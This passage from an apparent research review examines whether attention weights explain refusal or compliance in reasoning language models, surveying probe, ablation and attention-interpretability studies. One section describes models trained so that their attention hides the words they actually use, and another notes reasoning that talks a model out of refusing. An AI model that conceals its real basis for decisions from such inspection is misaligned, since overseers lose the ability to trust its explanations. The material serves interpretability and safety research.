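In each attention head, the tokens added by a longer trace increase the softmax denominator, which lowers attention to any two parts of the prompt by the same factor. This competition can't by itself explain a fall in the ratio of attention between them, so something else must change, such as the query or the distance to each part.

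*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) measured the effect of distance on attention separately from the effect of competition from other tokens. It used the scores before the softmax because the weights after it shrink automatically as the text grows. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B, the answer token's scores for important insights in the reasoning fell steadily as the distance to those insights grew. The paper measured only the last attention layer of each model, but the result suggests that a long trace can reduce attention to a prompt through distance as well as competition.

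Distance and competition may help explain the lower share of attention on harmful words in the prompt, if compliant traces tend to be longer. They less easily explain the higher share on harmful words in the reasoning, but there are simpler explanations for that.

### Refusals and compliant answers have different words

The shares average attention over answer tokens, which differ between refusals and compliant answers. A compliant answer about stealing a bike may describe locks, tools and times, and a model writing about these things is likely to attend to the same words in its reasoning. Much of a refusal consists of phrases such as "I can't help with that". The difference in attention could therefore be a result of compliance rather than a cause.

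An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that tokens about the theft put 12% of their attention to the reasoning on harmful words, and all other tokens put 4%. These figures are the same whether the model refuses or complies, and every token gives the reasoning the same total attention. A refusal has 5 tokens about the theft among its 30, and a compliant answer has 150 among its 300:

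$$\frac{5 \times 12\% + 25 \times 4\%}{30} \approx 5.3\%, \qquad \frac{150 \times 12\% + 150 \times 4\%}{300} = 8\%$$

The compliant answer has a share half as large again, although each kind of token attends in the same way in both answers.

The simplest control is to measure attention from the last token before the answer, as Hu and colleagues did in models without traces, so that the words of the answer can't affect the result.

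In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) took measurements at this position in six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. They trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, rather than adding up attention weights. Probes are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal values. They also measured how much each attention layer and feed-forward block raised the scores of refusal words relative to compliance words, and how much larger this effect was for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

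The probes could detect harmfulness at every position tested, though less well in the middle of the reasoning. The push towards refusal, however, stayed weak at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the trace. Just before the answer, the feed-forward blocks' total contribution to this push jumped to a median of 16.8, while attention layers showed no comparable increase. With reasoning switched off, the medians at the same point were 13.9 for feed-forward blocks and −1.5 for attention layers.

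This makes the last token before the answer a sensible place to measure, but it also suggests that attention weights miss much of what happens there, since the feed-forward blocks have no attention weights. The timing is less certain, because if the refusal words Weng and colleagues used are mainly words that open a refusal, such as "sorry", their measure could miss a decision the model had already expressed in other words in its trace.

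The same possibility limits the control. If the trace ends with "so I should refuse", the model has decided before the last token, and attention from that token may reflect the decision. A careful study would also use a query token from before the decision appears in the trace.

Another control separates the effect of the answer from that of the trace by swapping the answers. A researcher would need one prompt that led to compliance after one trace and refusal after another. She could attach each answer to each trace, run the four texts through the model without generating anything new, and compute the share on harmful reasoning words in each. The results might look like this:

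| | With the refusal | With the compliant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace that led to refusal | 5% | 9% |
| Trace that led to compliance | 7% | 11% |

In this invented case, the ordinary comparison is between 5% and 11%. The answer accounts for 4 of the 6 percentage points between them, and the trace for the other 2. A refusal after a trace full of plans is unnatural, so the model may process that text differently. With some prompts, the model may refuse on one attempt and comply on another after exactly the same trace. Its attention just before the answer is then identical in both cases, so any difference in the average share must come from the answer.

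### Compliant traces may contain more harmful words

A trace in which the model plans a theft probably contains more words for tools and crimes than one in which it rejects the request after two sentences. Those extra words alone would raise the within-span share, so a study should also report the density-adjusted ratio.

The share of attention on harmful prompt words has the same weakness. If two prompts contain the same request but one surrounds it with more harmless text, harmful words make up less of that prompt and will usually have a lower share. The best control is to run the same prompt many times and compare the traces that end in refusal with those that end in compliance. The prompt's length and number of harmful words are then the same in both groups, so they can't explain a difference in attention to the prompt.

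A high share of attention on harmful reasoning words might not mean that the answer uses them. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) measured attention while models solved a target problem that came after unrelated material. The middle and late layers kept attending to the earlier reasoning instead of staying focused on the target. If a model has discussed a theft at length before turning to something harmless, its answer may still attend to the words about theft.

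### The sample is small

One hundred cases are enough to detect a large difference. With groups of 42 and 58, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the average shares is about 0.4 standard deviations. Splitting the data to rule out the other explanations would require more cases. Sorting these 100 by three levels of trace length and three levels of harmful-word density would leave an average of about 11 cases in each of the nine groups, fewer than 5 of them compliant. Cases with similar prompts also provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases.

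A stronger study would choose its measure and threshold on one set of requests and test them on another. It should compare the result with a rule that always predicts refusal, which would be right in 58% of these cases. It should also compare the result with a baseline that predicts the outcome from the number of harmful words and the length of the trace, without attention weights. If attention weights don't improve on that baseline, they add no predictive information beyond the text.

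The results from the two other models make it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to Qwen3-8B, but the same team used the same procedure to get them, so they share the procedure's weaknesses. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication and no published null result. The lack of null results is only weak evidence for the pattern, because researchers who find no difference often don't publish.

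## When do attention weights explain a model's behaviour?

The pattern in Qwen3-8B would mean more if attention weights explained why the model refused or complied. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether they do, and much of the argument is about what counts as an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. If a model refuses to help steal a bike and puts a large weight on "steal", it is plausible that the word caused the refusal, but that explanation is faithful only if the word actually contributed.

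### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights faithfully explain the predictions of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update an internal state at each word. In their models, an attention layer weighted these states before the network made its prediction. They used two question-answering datasets and eight classification datasets, which included film reviews, news and hospital discharge summaries.

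"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient estimates how much the output would change if the word's vector changed slightly, and leave-one-out deletes the word and measures how the output changes. These two measures agreed well with each other but only weakly with attention.

Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights of trained networks, and also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction nearly the same. They found such weights easily. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights can't faithfully explain it.

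Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose a network judges a review by a weighted sum of its words' states, which have values of 1 for "brilliant", 0 for "and" and 1 for "moving". Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.8. Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 also give 0.8, although "moving" now has the largest weight instead of "brilliant".

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed highly weighted items instead. Their networks predicted ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews and topics for Yahoo Answers questions. In one of their designs, the last attention layer weights whole sentences. Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the prediction changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen sentence.

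| Dataset | Prediction changed without the top sentence | Prediction changed without a random sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Attention is therefore some indication of importance, since removing the sentence with the most attention changed the prediction about two to five times as often. But at least 85% of predictions stayed the same without that sentence. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because several sentences can carry the same signal, so any one of them is enough.

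They also removed items one at a time, in order of attention or of gradient, until the prediction changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the prediction with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. They often had to remove a large fraction of the text before the prediction changed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison with other measures convincing, but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace replaced those weights, separately for each text, with weights that no trained network had produced. The average IMDB review in the data has 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number, so a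 great many sets of weights can give the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, which doesn't have to be the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still relies on this argument, but also tests whether removing the most attended sentences changes the prediction.

To set a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. It minimised

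$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more value on different attention. This worked. On IMDB, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with an attention distance of 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69.

They then gave the weights to a simpler model that looks at each word on its own. If the alternative weights were just as good an explanation, they should help this model just as much. The table also shows results for the original type of network with all words weighted equally.

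| Dataset | Network with learned attention | Network with equal attention | Simple model with the original's weights | Simple model with the alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On the short reviews, networks with equal attention weights did almost as well as networks with learned weights. The same was true of two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those two because we can't learn much about attention as an explanation from a network that works almost as well without learned attention.

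The alternative weights were much worse guides on three of the four datasets. The IMDB result is the most convincing. On the diabetes data, the network that supplied the alternative weights had fallen to an F1 score of 0.690, so it was no longer a good copy of the original.

However, this test measures how useful the weights are to another model. It shows that the original weights tend to fall on informative words, which is some evidence for attention as an explanation, but the original network may not have relied on those words at those positions, because a recurrent network can spread information from one word over the states of its neighbours.

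The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that the alternative weights they found should concern anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

### What carries over to today's language models

All three studies used small classifiers with one or two attention layers, which are far simpler than a reasoning model.

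The point about alternative weights still holds, since a head computes a weighted sum and many sets of weights can give the same result. With more than a thousand heads, even more combinations of weights can do so. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also holds, because weights invented for one conversation tell us little about a model that would never compute them.

Their test with equal weights is harder to apply to language models. A language model that attended equally to all earlier text could hardly retrieve a particular word, so it would almost certainly fail. The test is useful for single heads. If a head's weights can be made equal without changing whether the model refuses, that head's attention to harmful words doesn't explain the refusal.

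Serrano and Smith warned that their results might not apply to models with several heads per layer, or to language modelling, where removing almost any attention weights changes the output a little. The second problem is smaller for refusals, because a study can classify each output as simply a refusal or not.

Their finding about mixed information probably carries over best to transformers, which mix information between tokens again in every attention layer. When their networks had no component that mixed information between words before attention, removing far fewer items changed the prediction, and attention ranked words about as well as gradients or better. The more information each state contained from other words, the less the weights revealed about the words themselves.

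### Models trained to hide their attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a model can use a word while giving it almost no attention. They chose words that a model needs for a task, such as "he" and "she" for telling whether a biography is about a man or a woman. During training they added a penalty

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - M),$$

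where $M$ is the attention mass on the chosen words. The penalty is zero when $M = 0$, about $0.7\lambda$ when $M = 0.5$ and about $4.6\lambda$ when $M = 0.99$. The model can therefore lower its penalty by moving attention elsewhere, but it loses accuracy if it stops using the words.

The table shows the results for BERT with $\lambda = 0.1$ and attention averaged over heads. The first column of numbers comes from models that never saw the chosen words.

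| Task and chosen words | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention | With the penalty: accuracy, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon (gender words) | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, 0.01% |
| Man or woman (pronouns) | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Sentiment (the review itself) | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.9%, under 0.01% |
| Student accepted or not (rank and percentile) | 68.2% | 74.7%, 2.6% | 76.2%, under 0.1% |

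In the second task, BERT's attention to the pronouns almost vanished, but its accuracy was still 27 percentage points higher than without the pronouns, so it must still have been using them. Smaller models sometimes failed to use words that received little attention. For example, on the sentiment task, a recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6% when the penalty removed its attention to the review.

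Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which the smaller models got around the penalty:

- The recurrent network passed information about pronouns to neighbouring words. When the researchers set its attention to the pronouns to exactly zero after training, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly.
- A simpler model, whose words couldn't exchange information, made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that a tiny weight still carried a large signal. With attention to the pronouns set to zero, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

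They didn't establish how BERT did it. In BERT, they had blocked the exchange of information between the chosen words and the rest of the text, so the model could not have passed the chosen words' information to neighbouring words.

They also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced the prediction of a person's occupation. With ordinary attention, the students said yes for 66% of predictions. With penalised attention they said yes for none, although both models used gender. The students also rated how well the highlights captured the reasons for the predictions, giving the penalised ones 2.67 out of 4 and the ordinary ones 3.00. The sample is tiny, but the result shows how an explanation can remain plausible when it is no longer faithful.

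Low attention to a harmful word doesn't show that the word had no effect on the answer. Answer tokens may put almost no weight on "steal" because they can attend instead to later tokens in the prompt or the trace, whose representations already contain information about the word's meaning.

Pruthi and colleagues trained their models to hide attention, so their results show that this is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary models. However, transformers normally pass information between tokens and vary the size of the tokens' vectors. The penalty only encouraged the models to use these mechanisms to hide attention. Rewarding a reasoning model for low attention to harmful words would encourage the same behaviour, and the measure would lose most of its value as evidence.

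### A weight ignores the size of what it carries

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write an attention head's output for query token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j),$$

where $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the head's last learned transformation. They measure the contribution of token $j$ by the length of the whole product, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of by $a_{ij}$ alone.

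Suppose a head gives the attention sink a weight of 0.5 and "steal" a weight of 0.1. If the sink's vector has a length of 0.1 and that of "steal" a length of 2, their contributions are

$$0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2.$$

The sink gets five times as much attention, but "steal" contributes four times as much to the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured both quantities in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token that marks the end of each passage had very large weights but contributed little. Its weight and the length of its vector had a correlation of −0.69, so its vector was usually short in heads that attended to it strongly. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

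Their result for rare words may matter more here. They ranked words from most to least frequent and found that a word's rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of common words mainly by shortening their vectors.

Many harmful words, such as the names of drugs and weapons, are rarer than most words around them. If current language models give rarer words longer vectors, as BERT does, attention weights would understate how much harmful words contribute. For example, if harmful and harmless words have equal weights but the harmful words' vectors are 1.5 times as long, the density-adjusted ratio is 1 (no preference), even though each harmful word contributes 1.5 times as much as a harmless one. This is a guess until someone measures the vector lengths in a reasoning model.

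The correction requires storing only one extra number per token and head, because the length of $f(x_j)$ doesn't depend on the query token. The corrected scores no longer sum to 1, so a researcher has to divide each score by their total to get shares.

The length of the vector a token contributes still doesn't show its direction. Two tokens can contribute long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel out, and a long vector can affect the topic of the answer without affecting whether the model refuses.

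### Later layers attend to mixed information

Above the first layer, the states that a head attends to contain information from other words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, a way to track this mixing.

Rollout starts from the average attention of all heads in a layer, $\bar{A}^{(l)}$, which is a table with one row per query token. Each token also keeps its own running state from one layer to the next. The usual way to represent this is to count half of the result as the token's own state and half as what attention brings in:

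$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$$

Here $I$ is a table in which every token attends only to itself. Multiplying the tables of all layers gives each input token's share of the final state. With two layers, the product is $R = \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$.

Take "steal the card" again, with invented weights. In layer 1, "the" attends mostly to "steal". In layer 2, "card" attends mostly to "the".

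| Attention | to "steal" | to "the" | to "card" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from "the" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Layer 1, from "card" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, from "card" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

After we mix in each token's own state, the three rows become (0.4, 0.6, 0), (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). The word "steal" can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0). The share of "steal" in the final state of "card" is then

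$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.55 \times 0.05 \approx 0.24.$$

The largest part, 0.16, comes through "the". A plain average over the two layers would give "steal" only 0.10 and "the" 0.45, compared with 0.27 for "the" from rollout.

For a reasoning model, attention rollout moves some credit from the trace back to the prompt, because the states of trace tokens contain information from the prompt. But rollout doesn't capture all of the prompt's influence. When a model writes "steal" in its trace, the prompt influenced which word it chose. That word then enters the first layer as a new input, and rollout gives the trace full credit for it.

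The attention sink causes a more serious problem. Suppose every token puts half its attention on the sink in each of 36 layers. After the mixing step, a quarter of the remaining credit goes to the sink in every layer. It can't come back, because the first token attends only to itself. The share left for all other tokens is

$$0.75^{36} \approx 0.00003.$$

A researcher would have to remove the sink from each layer and rescale the weights before multiplying them.

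Rollout also assumes that attention combines tokens in simple proportions and that nothing else changes them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what rollout calculates, not for how the model's hidden states develop. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout doesn't depend on which output the model favours. It therefore can't distinguish a word that pushed the model towards refusal from one that pushed it towards compliance.

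Attention rollout did poorly in the published comparison using a generative model. *AtMan* (2023) tested how precisely different methods picked out the relevant text in SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Rollout scored 23.1 out of 100, while *AtMan*'s own method, which changes attention weights and measures the effect on the output, scored 73.7. The comparison isn't entirely fair to rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema designed for classifiers that read a whole text at once. It is also closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, because it scores methods on picking out the text that a person would consider relevant.

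Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method, attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from an input token to the final state. The computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout. A trace ten times as long would take 10,000 times as much computation, so attention flow isn't practical for reasoning models.

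### Computation outside attention

Even a perfect account of where information comes from would leave out what the model does with it. Suppose two models have identical attention weights and value vectors, and both carry the meaning of "steal" to the end of the prompt. If one model's feed-forward block uses that information to make "Sorry" more likely and the other's uses it to make "Sure" more likely, the first model can refuse while the second complies.

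Weng and colleagues measured something similar in Qwen models just before the answer, but attention may still have supplied the information that the feed-forward blocks used.

### Learning which heads to trust

One response to these gaps is to use attention only as a description and measure influence in some other way. In their study of models that drive cars, Lin and colleagues (not the team that counted attention to harmful words) report what share of attention goes to the image, the instructions and the text written so far. They call these shares descriptive. To measure how much the reasoning contributes to a decision, they replace it with meaningless tokens of the same length and calculate

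$$c_r = \log p(\text{decision} \mid \text{reasoning}) - \log p(\text{decision} \mid \text{replaced reasoning}),$$

with the image and the instructions unchanged. A value near zero means that the model didn't use the reasoning. In a related test, they swapped the model's reasoning for an incorrect version, and its F1 score on navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. That is far better evidence of influence than a high attention share would be, at least for decisions about driving.

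*Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why anyone would still use attention, since other methods already existed for measuring how important each word is. The best answer is that attention can take less computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that methods based on removing text need at least 32 extra passes through the model per response to match their learned head weights, which need less than one.

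Their method relies on some heads being much better guides than others. In one example, a model reads a report of an American football game and states the distances of three field goals. A head in layer 19 puts large weights on the three distances in the report, while two other heads attend to unrelated text. The plain average over heads gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures to check whether attention scores predict the effect of removing text. One removes the five highest-scoring pieces and records

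$$\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{full text}) - \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{text without the top five}).$$

If the response's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, for example, the result is about 2.3. The other measure tests how well the scores predict the effects of removing many random sets of pieces. It compares the predicted order of the effects with the actual order, and is 1 if the two orders are the same.

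On both measures, the learned weights consistently beat the gradient and the plain average. The tests used 400 examples from each of six datasets.

A practical test supports this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 4,000 questions that each came with several passages, most of them irrelevant, and kept only the passages with the highest scores. This improved the model's answers more than choosing passages by the plain average or by 32 removals per response. If the scores were only noise, discarding passages would more likely have made the answers worse.

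This is the strongest case for attention so far, because it tests the attention weights against changes in the output. The learned head weights can also compensate for some of the gaps described above. If a head attends mostly to tokens with short value vectors, removing those tokens will have little effect, so the method will learn to give that head less weight.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues capped the reasoning and answer at 4,096 tokens and left out cases in which the model was still reasoning at that point, so we don't know how well their method works on very long reasoning traces.

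The method also adds up the influence of separate pieces of text, which gives misleading scores when either of two pieces is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose a model refuses with a probability of 0.9 if "steal" appears in the prompt, in the trace or in both, and 0.1 if it appears in neither. When both copies are present, removing one has no effect. But the refusal probability across random removals averages 0.9 when a given copy is present and 0.5 when it is absent. The best additive score therefore gives each copy an influence of 0.4, and predicts that removing either one would make refusal much less likely. Since traces often begin by restating the request, many harmful words will appear in both the prompt and the trace.

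## Does attention to harmful words determine refusal?

Attention to a harmful word can cause a refusal only if it occurs before the outcome is fixed. Researchers have mostly looked for that point with probes, which use a model's activations instead of its attention weights.

### How a probe reads a refusal signal

A refusal probe takes the running state of one token, multiplies each number in it by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

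$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the state, $w$ holds the coefficients and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a state has only two numbers, (1.5, 0.5), the coefficients are (2, −1) and the constant is −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a refusal probability of 0.82. A state of (0.5, 1) gives a total of −1 and a probability of 0.27.

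To fit the coefficients, researchers record states from conversations with known outcomes and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match those outcomes as closely as possible. A successful probe shows that the state contains information about refusal, but it doesn't show whether the model uses this information or which words it came from.

What the probe learns also depends on its training examples. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe trained on 256 states from the last token before the answer, which was right on over 95% of new examples. In the training data, the refusals all followed harmful requests and the compliant answers all followed harmless ones. A probe that recognised only whether the request was harmful could therefore have scored just as well.

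### A drop at the end of the reasoning

Yin and colleagues applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the refusal score rose gradually, stayed high for most of the reasoning and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, around the closing marker. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Before the drop, the unsafe models scored about as high as safer models from the same family.

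The reasoning seems to contribute to the drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing marker early, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse, which the model suppresses at the last moment. Given how they trained the probe, the high scores may mainly show that the model represents the request as harmful. This would fit the results of Weng and colleagues, who detected harmfulness throughout the reasoning but found only a weak push towards refusal until just before the answer. The drop is harder to explain this way, because the request doesn't become less harmful. But the model's representation of the harm can weaken, as it did after the self-jailbreaking sentences that Yong and Bach studied.

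### Switching off attention heads

The closing tokens are almost the same in every conversation, so whatever makes the refusal score fall there must reach them from earlier text through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore looked for the heads responsible. For each head, they took what it alone adds to the running state at the closing tokens, $\Delta h$, and applied the probe without the final conversion to a probability:

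$$s = w \cdot \Delta h + b$$

A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. The researchers switched off the strongest ones by multiplying their outputs by zero. With about 3% of heads off, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of the requests in two test sets, compared with between 19% and 38% for two of the unmodified models. If the 3% refers to all heads, that is about 31 of the 1,024 heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

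Switching off these heads also raised the refusal score, but that was almost inevitable because the researchers had chosen heads that lower it. The fall in harmful answers is better evidence that the heads matter. That evidence would be stronger if the researchers also switched off the same number of random heads and tested harmless requests, since a damaged model might refuse more of everything. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that switching off heads can harm other abilities and that the rest of the model may compensate. They switched off at most 3% of heads when generating answers because removing many can make the text collapse.

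They chose the heads by their effect on the refusal signal, not by their attention to harmful words. They suspect that the heads attend to specific earlier content that triggers the change, but they didn't measure whether that content is a harmful word, an excuse for the user, a half-finished plan, an ordinary phrase or something else. Computing the density-adjusted ratio for these heads and comparing it with the ratio for the other heads would take little work.

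In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose attention heads by where they attend, but the text they measured attention to contained no harmful words. They studied Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning. On 300 harmful requests, four of these models gave harmful answers 14% to 23% of the time with reasoning and 7% to 15% without it. When reasoning is off, the chat format still contains the markers that open and close the reasoning, with only line breaks between them. In the 4-billion-parameter model, some heads attended strongly to this empty span when the model was about to begin its answer. With reasoning on, the example head they show attended instead to the word "assistant" in the chat format.

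Removing the heads that attend to the empty span lowered the refusal score more than removing random heads did. Yan and colleagues think these heads support refusal by steering the model away from rationalising the request. The heads may instead be using information about what the user wants, which the states of the empty span's tokens can hold because the span comes after the whole request. In either case, attention that supports refusal fell on line breaks and markers, so a measure that adds up attention to harmful words would have missed it.

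| | Yin and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose the heads | Effect on the refusal score | Attention to the empty reasoning span |
| Where most of the heads are | Deeper layers | Lower layers |
| Effect of removing them | Refusal score rose, harmful answers fell | Refusal score fell |
| Comparison with random heads | None reported | Yes |

Yan and colleagues ran a similar test on the feed-forward blocks, zeroing the values most closely tied to explicit refusals. This increased harmful answers by 13 percentage points on average, while zeroing the same number of random values reduced them by 2. But the values weren't specific to safety, since zeroing them also cut accuracy in mathematics by 18 points, compared with 7 for the random ones.

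Their training experiments show that a model can become less likely to refuse after training on text with no harmful words. They trained eight models on worked solutions to school maths problems. In one version of the solutions, the reasoning took shortcuts, such as confirming a first answer without checking it. In the other, which was about as long, a language model had removed the shortcuts. The share of harmful answers rose by about 15 percentage points on average with the shortcuts and by about 2 points without them. In a separate check, training only to copy parts of the same kind of maths text left the share almost unchanged.

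### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues found that whether a model will refuse is often predictable at the start of its reasoning, although the refusal cliff suggests that the outcome is settled late. They trained a probe on the state of the first reasoning token in four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b) to predict whether the final response would be a refusal.

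They report its success as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant answer. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three refusals have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two compliant answers have 0.5 and 0.2. A refusal can be paired with a compliant answer in six ways, and the refusal scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

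The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. With harmful and harmless prompts pooled, it was between 0.90 and 0.97, probably because differences between the two kinds of prompt also helped prediction. The first word of the reasoning predicted poorly, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60 on the pooled prompts, so the probe wasn't relying only on that word. In probes on the prompt tokens, the signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

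This doesn't quite show that the model has already decided. If it always begins its reasoning with "Okay", the state of that token is the same in every run of a given prompt, and so is the probe's prediction. The probe then can't distinguish the runs where the model refuses from those where it complies. Its success must come from differences between prompts, some of which may be simple. For example, gpt-oss-20b complied with 23% of the harmful prompts from one source and 45% of those from another, so identifying the source alone would help predict refusal. A classifier given the text of the prompt would be a harder baseline to beat than one given only the first word of the reasoning.

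Ri and colleagues also tested how much the rest of the reasoning matters. They wrote eight traces per prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and generated eight final responses from each cut. If $q$ is the fraction of these responses that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 when all eight agree, 0.44 when one differs and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut. One way to get such a figure is for six cuts out of ten to give unanimous responses and the other four to give one dissenting response each, which averages 0.175.

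They conclude that outcomes rarely change after the first 20% of the reasoning. That follows if the model continued reasoning after each cut, but they don't say clearly whether it did. If it had to answer immediately, agreement at 20% shows only that the responses would have agreed at that point, and the remaining reasoning could still have changed them.

Ri and colleagues' analysis of single sentences is more direct. Three language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance at least once. For each change, they generated 100 responses from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters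 of the changes happened when at least 95% of the responses already had the same outcome.

With 100 responses on each side, the test would often miss a shift of less than about 14 percentage points from an even split, so some of the changes may have had small effects that it missed. The changes that had a significant effect nearly always moved the refusal rate in the direction the text implied.

The majority outcome over 32 runs was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. In the remaining cases, reasoning made three of the models comply more and gpt-oss-20b refuse more, with both harmful and harmless prompts.

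For many prompts, the model's choice was predictable long before the answer, so attention measured from the answer shows how the model carries out that choice. This applies to the pattern Lin and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B, because that model is one of the four in which the probe worked.

Ri and colleagues' sampling method can show when the outcome of a particular run becomes nearly certain. If the refusal rate is 60% after the third sentence and 98% after the fourth, attention during the fourth sentence could have affected the outcome, but attention during the answer almost certainly came too late to change it.

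### Do the two findings conflict?

The probe can predict compliance from the first token of the reasoning even if the refusal signal stays high until the last tokens. Yin and colleagues report the average refusal score, while an AUROC depends only on whether refusals score higher than compliant answers. The measurements from the two probes are therefore compatible, and Ri and colleagues describe their work as complementing the refusal cliff.

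Suppose scores stay around 0.90 for most of the reasoning in conversations that end in refusal, and around 0.80 in those that end in compliance. Both groups appear to be heading for refusal, but if scores vary little within each group, a probe can separate them almost perfectly. The compliant group's scores may then fall to 0.20 at the closing tokens. This fall happens late, but it was predictable from the earlier scores.

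Another result from Ri and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They measured the distance between the two groups' average states, relative to the variation within each group. The distance was large at the first reasoning token, small in the middle and large again at the end. The groups would move apart at the end if only one of them lost its refusal signal. The same U shape appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which Yin and colleagues also studied, so the two papers' findings can't differ only because they used different models.

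The interpretations are harder to reconcile than the measurements. If a model stayed on course to refuse until the last few tokens, its compliance shouldn't be so predictable at the start. It seems more likely that the high scores reflect recognition of the harm, and that this recognition often isn't enough to make the model refuse. Running both probes on the same conversations, and generating answers from several points in the reasoning, would show whether this is right.

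### A drop at the first token

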